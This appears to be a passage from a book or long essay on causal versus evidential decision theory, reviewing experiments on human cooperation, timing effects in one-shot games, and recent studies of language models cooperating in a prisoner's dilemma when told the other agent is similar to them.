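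Evidence on the effect of payoffs is similarly inconclusive. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had each participant play once, in one of four games that differed only in the reward for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose with the reward, from 23% to 60%, and participants' beliefs about how many others would cooperate closely tracked this increase. EDT predicts a change in this direction. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, raising the reward from 3 to 4 lowers the probability of a match that an EDT player needs before cooperating from 71% to 62.5%. But a larger reward also means that a player who wants to be kind gives up less by cooperating.

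Kindness does not seem to be the main reason people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, by Cox, Karam and Murphy, compares games played with and without a human counterpart. In every game, people cooperated slightly less without a human counterpart, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who cooperate when nobody else can benefit aren't doing it out of fairness. They might feel that their choice influences the result, or they might not have understood the game.

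*Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* argues that many participants mentally replace the dilemma with an "assurance game", in which each player would rather cooperate provided that the other does. They then cooperate if they expect their partner to, whether that expectation comes from trust in people generally or from a sense of control over the partner. This would explain a good deal of cooperation between strangers, but it fits Shafir and Tversky's figures poorly, because 84% of the people who knew that the other player had cooperated defected even though they had the assurance they needed.

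### When the other player has already moved

An illusion of control should depend on timing, because it is easier to feel that you can influence a choice someone is about to make than one they made an hour ago. In *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998) varied whether the other player had already chosen, while keeping that choice hidden. People cooperated more when the other player had not yet chosen, which Morris and colleagues took as evidence of such an illusion.

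CDT doesn't predict this difference, and neither does EDT unless the order of moves changes how closely the two choices match. The players seem to have treated the past as fixed and the future as open, which is the popular version of CDT's asymmetry, based on time rather than causal dependence.

A sense of obligation, which an earlier chapter, *Time of decision, ethical obligation, and causal illusion* (1995), mentions in its title, is another possible explanation, but it would more naturally produce the opposite result. Someone who moves second may feel bound to repay trust that the first player has already shown, while someone who moves first has nothing to repay. An EDT theorist could say that a player thinks of a finished choice as someone else's and an unfinished one as more like her own, so she perceives a weaker correlation with the finished choice. This is possible, but it needs separate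 evidence about how similar players think they are.

People also seem to treat the past and the future differently when they bet on another person's unseen choice. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, one trying to match and the other to mismatch. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Colin Camerer and Risto Karjalainen in which the mismatcher preferred to pick a side when moving first, but to leave the pick to a randomizing device when moving second, still without seeing the other's choice. The odds are the same in both positions, so this suggests that people are more comfortable betting on something that has not happened yet than on something that has already happened out of sight.

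### Hidden first moves in other games

*Virtual observability* is a related hypothesis in economics that players who know the order of moves behave as if later players could see earlier moves. It does not by itself explain extra cooperation by first movers in the prisoner's dilemma, because a first player who imagined being seen by a selfish opponent would still have no reason to cooperate. To explain that cooperation, one has to suppose that first movers have a different illusion, in which the other player copies them.

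Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, studied virtual observability in two games, one in which people bargain over how to divide a sum of money and the "weak-link" coordination game. In the weak-link game, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7, and each player's payoff depends on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Everyone earns 1.3 if all choose 7 and 0.7 if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only 0.1. The researchers had people choose either at the same time or one after another without seeing earlier choices. They found that timing affected behaviour in both games, "but not substantially". In the weak-link game, average effort was about one level higher when people moved in turn.

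Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, argues that even this effect came from repetition. The groups stayed together for several rounds, the same person always went first, and everyone saw the results after each round. A first mover could therefore choose high effort early to show the others what to expect later. Li repeated the experiment in Shanghai with fixed groups of three and again found a difference of about one level. When he reshuffled nine students into new groups every round, average effort was 3.3 at the start and about 1.2 in the last three rounds, even though the students moved in turn.

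Li does not report a version of the game in which reshuffled groups moved together, so the reshuffling alone might have lowered effort. His second experiment is a better comparison, with 42 students playing a two-player game, also with new partners in every round. The students chose the cautious option 79% of the time when they moved in turn (158 of 200 choices) and 77% when they moved together (170 of 220). The rates in individual sessions ranged from 59% to 92%, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of timing.

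Li also labeled the members of fixed groups "first", "second" and "last" but had them choose at the same time. Effort rose as much as before. A publicly known ranking alone was apparently enough to help people coordinate.

Even a solid timing effect in these games would not show that people reject CDT's asymmetry. If everybody expects the group to follow the first player's lead, a high effort is the best reply to what the others will probably do. A CDT agent could therefore hold the others' choices fixed and still choose 7. The order of moves would change what the agent expects the others to do, but that expectation would be the same for every option it compares. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no such change in expectations can lead a selfish CDT agent to cooperate.

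Capra and colleagues therefore looked for timing effects in games without such a convention. One was the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower amount, but the player who claimed it also gets a reward and the other loses a penalty. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. A first mover who imagined that the second player could see their claim would expect to be slightly undercut whatever they claimed, and should therefore claim 8 to lose as little as possible.

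First movers instead claimed less than second movers, 5.57 on average against 6.14, and 37% of them made the equilibrium claim of 4, against 15% of second movers. Evidential reasoning doesn't explain this well either, because a player's own high claim would be a sign that a similar player also claims high. Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first made people think more strategically. The order of moves made no significant difference in the other game, in which an investor decides how much to send to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Both games were played only once and without feedback, so Li's explanation of the earlier results doesn't apply to them.

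Together, these experiments are evidence that timing affects choices, though the effect varies a great deal between games and even changes direction. It seems too irregular to result from a single decision rule, whether causal or evidential.

### Language models that hear they are alike

Experimenters can specify in a prompt how similar a language model is to the other player, whereas with people they can only guess how similar a player thinks the other one is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximize their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The prompt added that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and that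 the other agent had the same information. They collected ten answers at each level of similarity.

When the prompt left out similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and went back to defecting as the score approached 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

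An EDT agent's threshold for cooperating depends on what "X% similar" means. It could mean that the other agent copies the EDT agent's choice with probability X and otherwise defects, or that it makes the same choice with probability X and otherwise the opposite one. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation. On the first reading, the expected payoff is XR for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates when X is above 1/R. On the second reading, if a lone defector gets R + 1, the expected payoff is still XR for cooperating but X + (1 − X)(R + 1) for defecting.

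| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Threshold if a dissimilar agent defects | Threshold if a dissimilar agent does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

Kundu and colleagues ran all three versions. With the larger payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. This fits the first reading and rules out the second for these models, as expected of an agent that calculates as EDT recommends. The models' written reasoning often included the same calculation. For example, Gemini 3 Flash derived the 50% threshold, then defected at 20% similarity and cooperated at 60%.

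GPT-5.4 mini instead followed CDT in its written reasoning, taking the other agent's move as given and noting that defecting scored more either way. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes reasoned one way and sometimes the other. At 80% similarity, some of its answers compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, as the second reading requires. At 100%, it argued that an identical reasoner would also see that defection was dominant, so both would defect. A CDT theorist would accept that argument, but it is odd for the same model to give it more weight when the similarity is perfect.

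### Reacting to a label

Other results weaken the case for the evidential interpretation. In one condition, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with either agent. An EDT agent should ignore such a score because it is no evidence of how the other agent will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized the score as noise, but when it was 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

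The wording also affected whether models cooperated. Telling a model that the other agent is 20% different from it should have the same effect as saying that the two are 80% similar. But when the researchers gave the difference instead of the similarity, Gemma 4 stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every level. Three of the nine models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In these cases, the word "similar" seems to have worked as a hint to cooperate.

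Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing sets of questions. One set, published by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues in 2025, covers Newcomb-like problems. Agreement on it should be unusually relevant, since some of the questions are directly about whether similarity is a reason to cooperate. Yet in a game where mutual defection gave each model 1 point and mutual cooperation gave each 2, the models averaged 1.43 points with similarity scores from this set and 1.73 with scores from a set of moral dilemmas.

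A single score also doesn't show which answers the models agree on. Two models that consistently endorse two-boxing would agree perfectly on the Newcomb-like questions, and their shared answers would be good evidence that both will defect. Cooperating in response to a high score is reasonable only if an agent's own choice is still open and it expects the other agent to choose the same way.

Kundu and colleagues also mention a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), which found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other agent to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. They also mention Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, a trend first reported by Oesterheld and colleagues. If the trend holds, small models like GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be a poor guide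 to their makers' larger ones.

### From answers to actions

A model's move in the games of Kundu and colleagues is better evidence of how it would act than its opinion about Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have written a great deal about Newcomb's problem, and a model may have learned to repeat one side's arguments without applying them elsewhere. But the points in these games exist only in the prompt, which also provides a payoff table and a similarity score. An agent negotiating for a customer would have to notice for itself that the other agent runs on the same model, and then decide whether this matters.

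Kundu and colleagues used another language model to sort the models' written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. "Superrationality", the idea that similar players will reach the same decision, appeared in up to 96% of cases when similarity was high. This is good evidence of what the models wrote before choosing, but it doesn't establish that the argument produced the choice. People's accounts of their own choices need similar caution, since most of Quattrone and Tversky's students denied deliberately changing how long they held their arms in cold water, although their times had changed.

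The games with similarity scores do not test the asymmetry between past and future either, since both agents choose at once. Researchers could test it by giving a model three versions of the same dilemma, with the other agent's hidden move made an hour before the model's, at the same time, or an hour after. CDT's answer would usually be the same in all three versions, and so would EDT's, but a model that had picked up the human habit would cooperate more when the other agent had yet to move.

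Another test would be to ask the model how likely the other agent is to cooperate, before and after the model chooses. If the model follows EDT, its estimate after choosing should equal the estimate it had already made conditional on that choice, whereas if it follows CDT, the estimate it used to compare its options may change once it has chosen.
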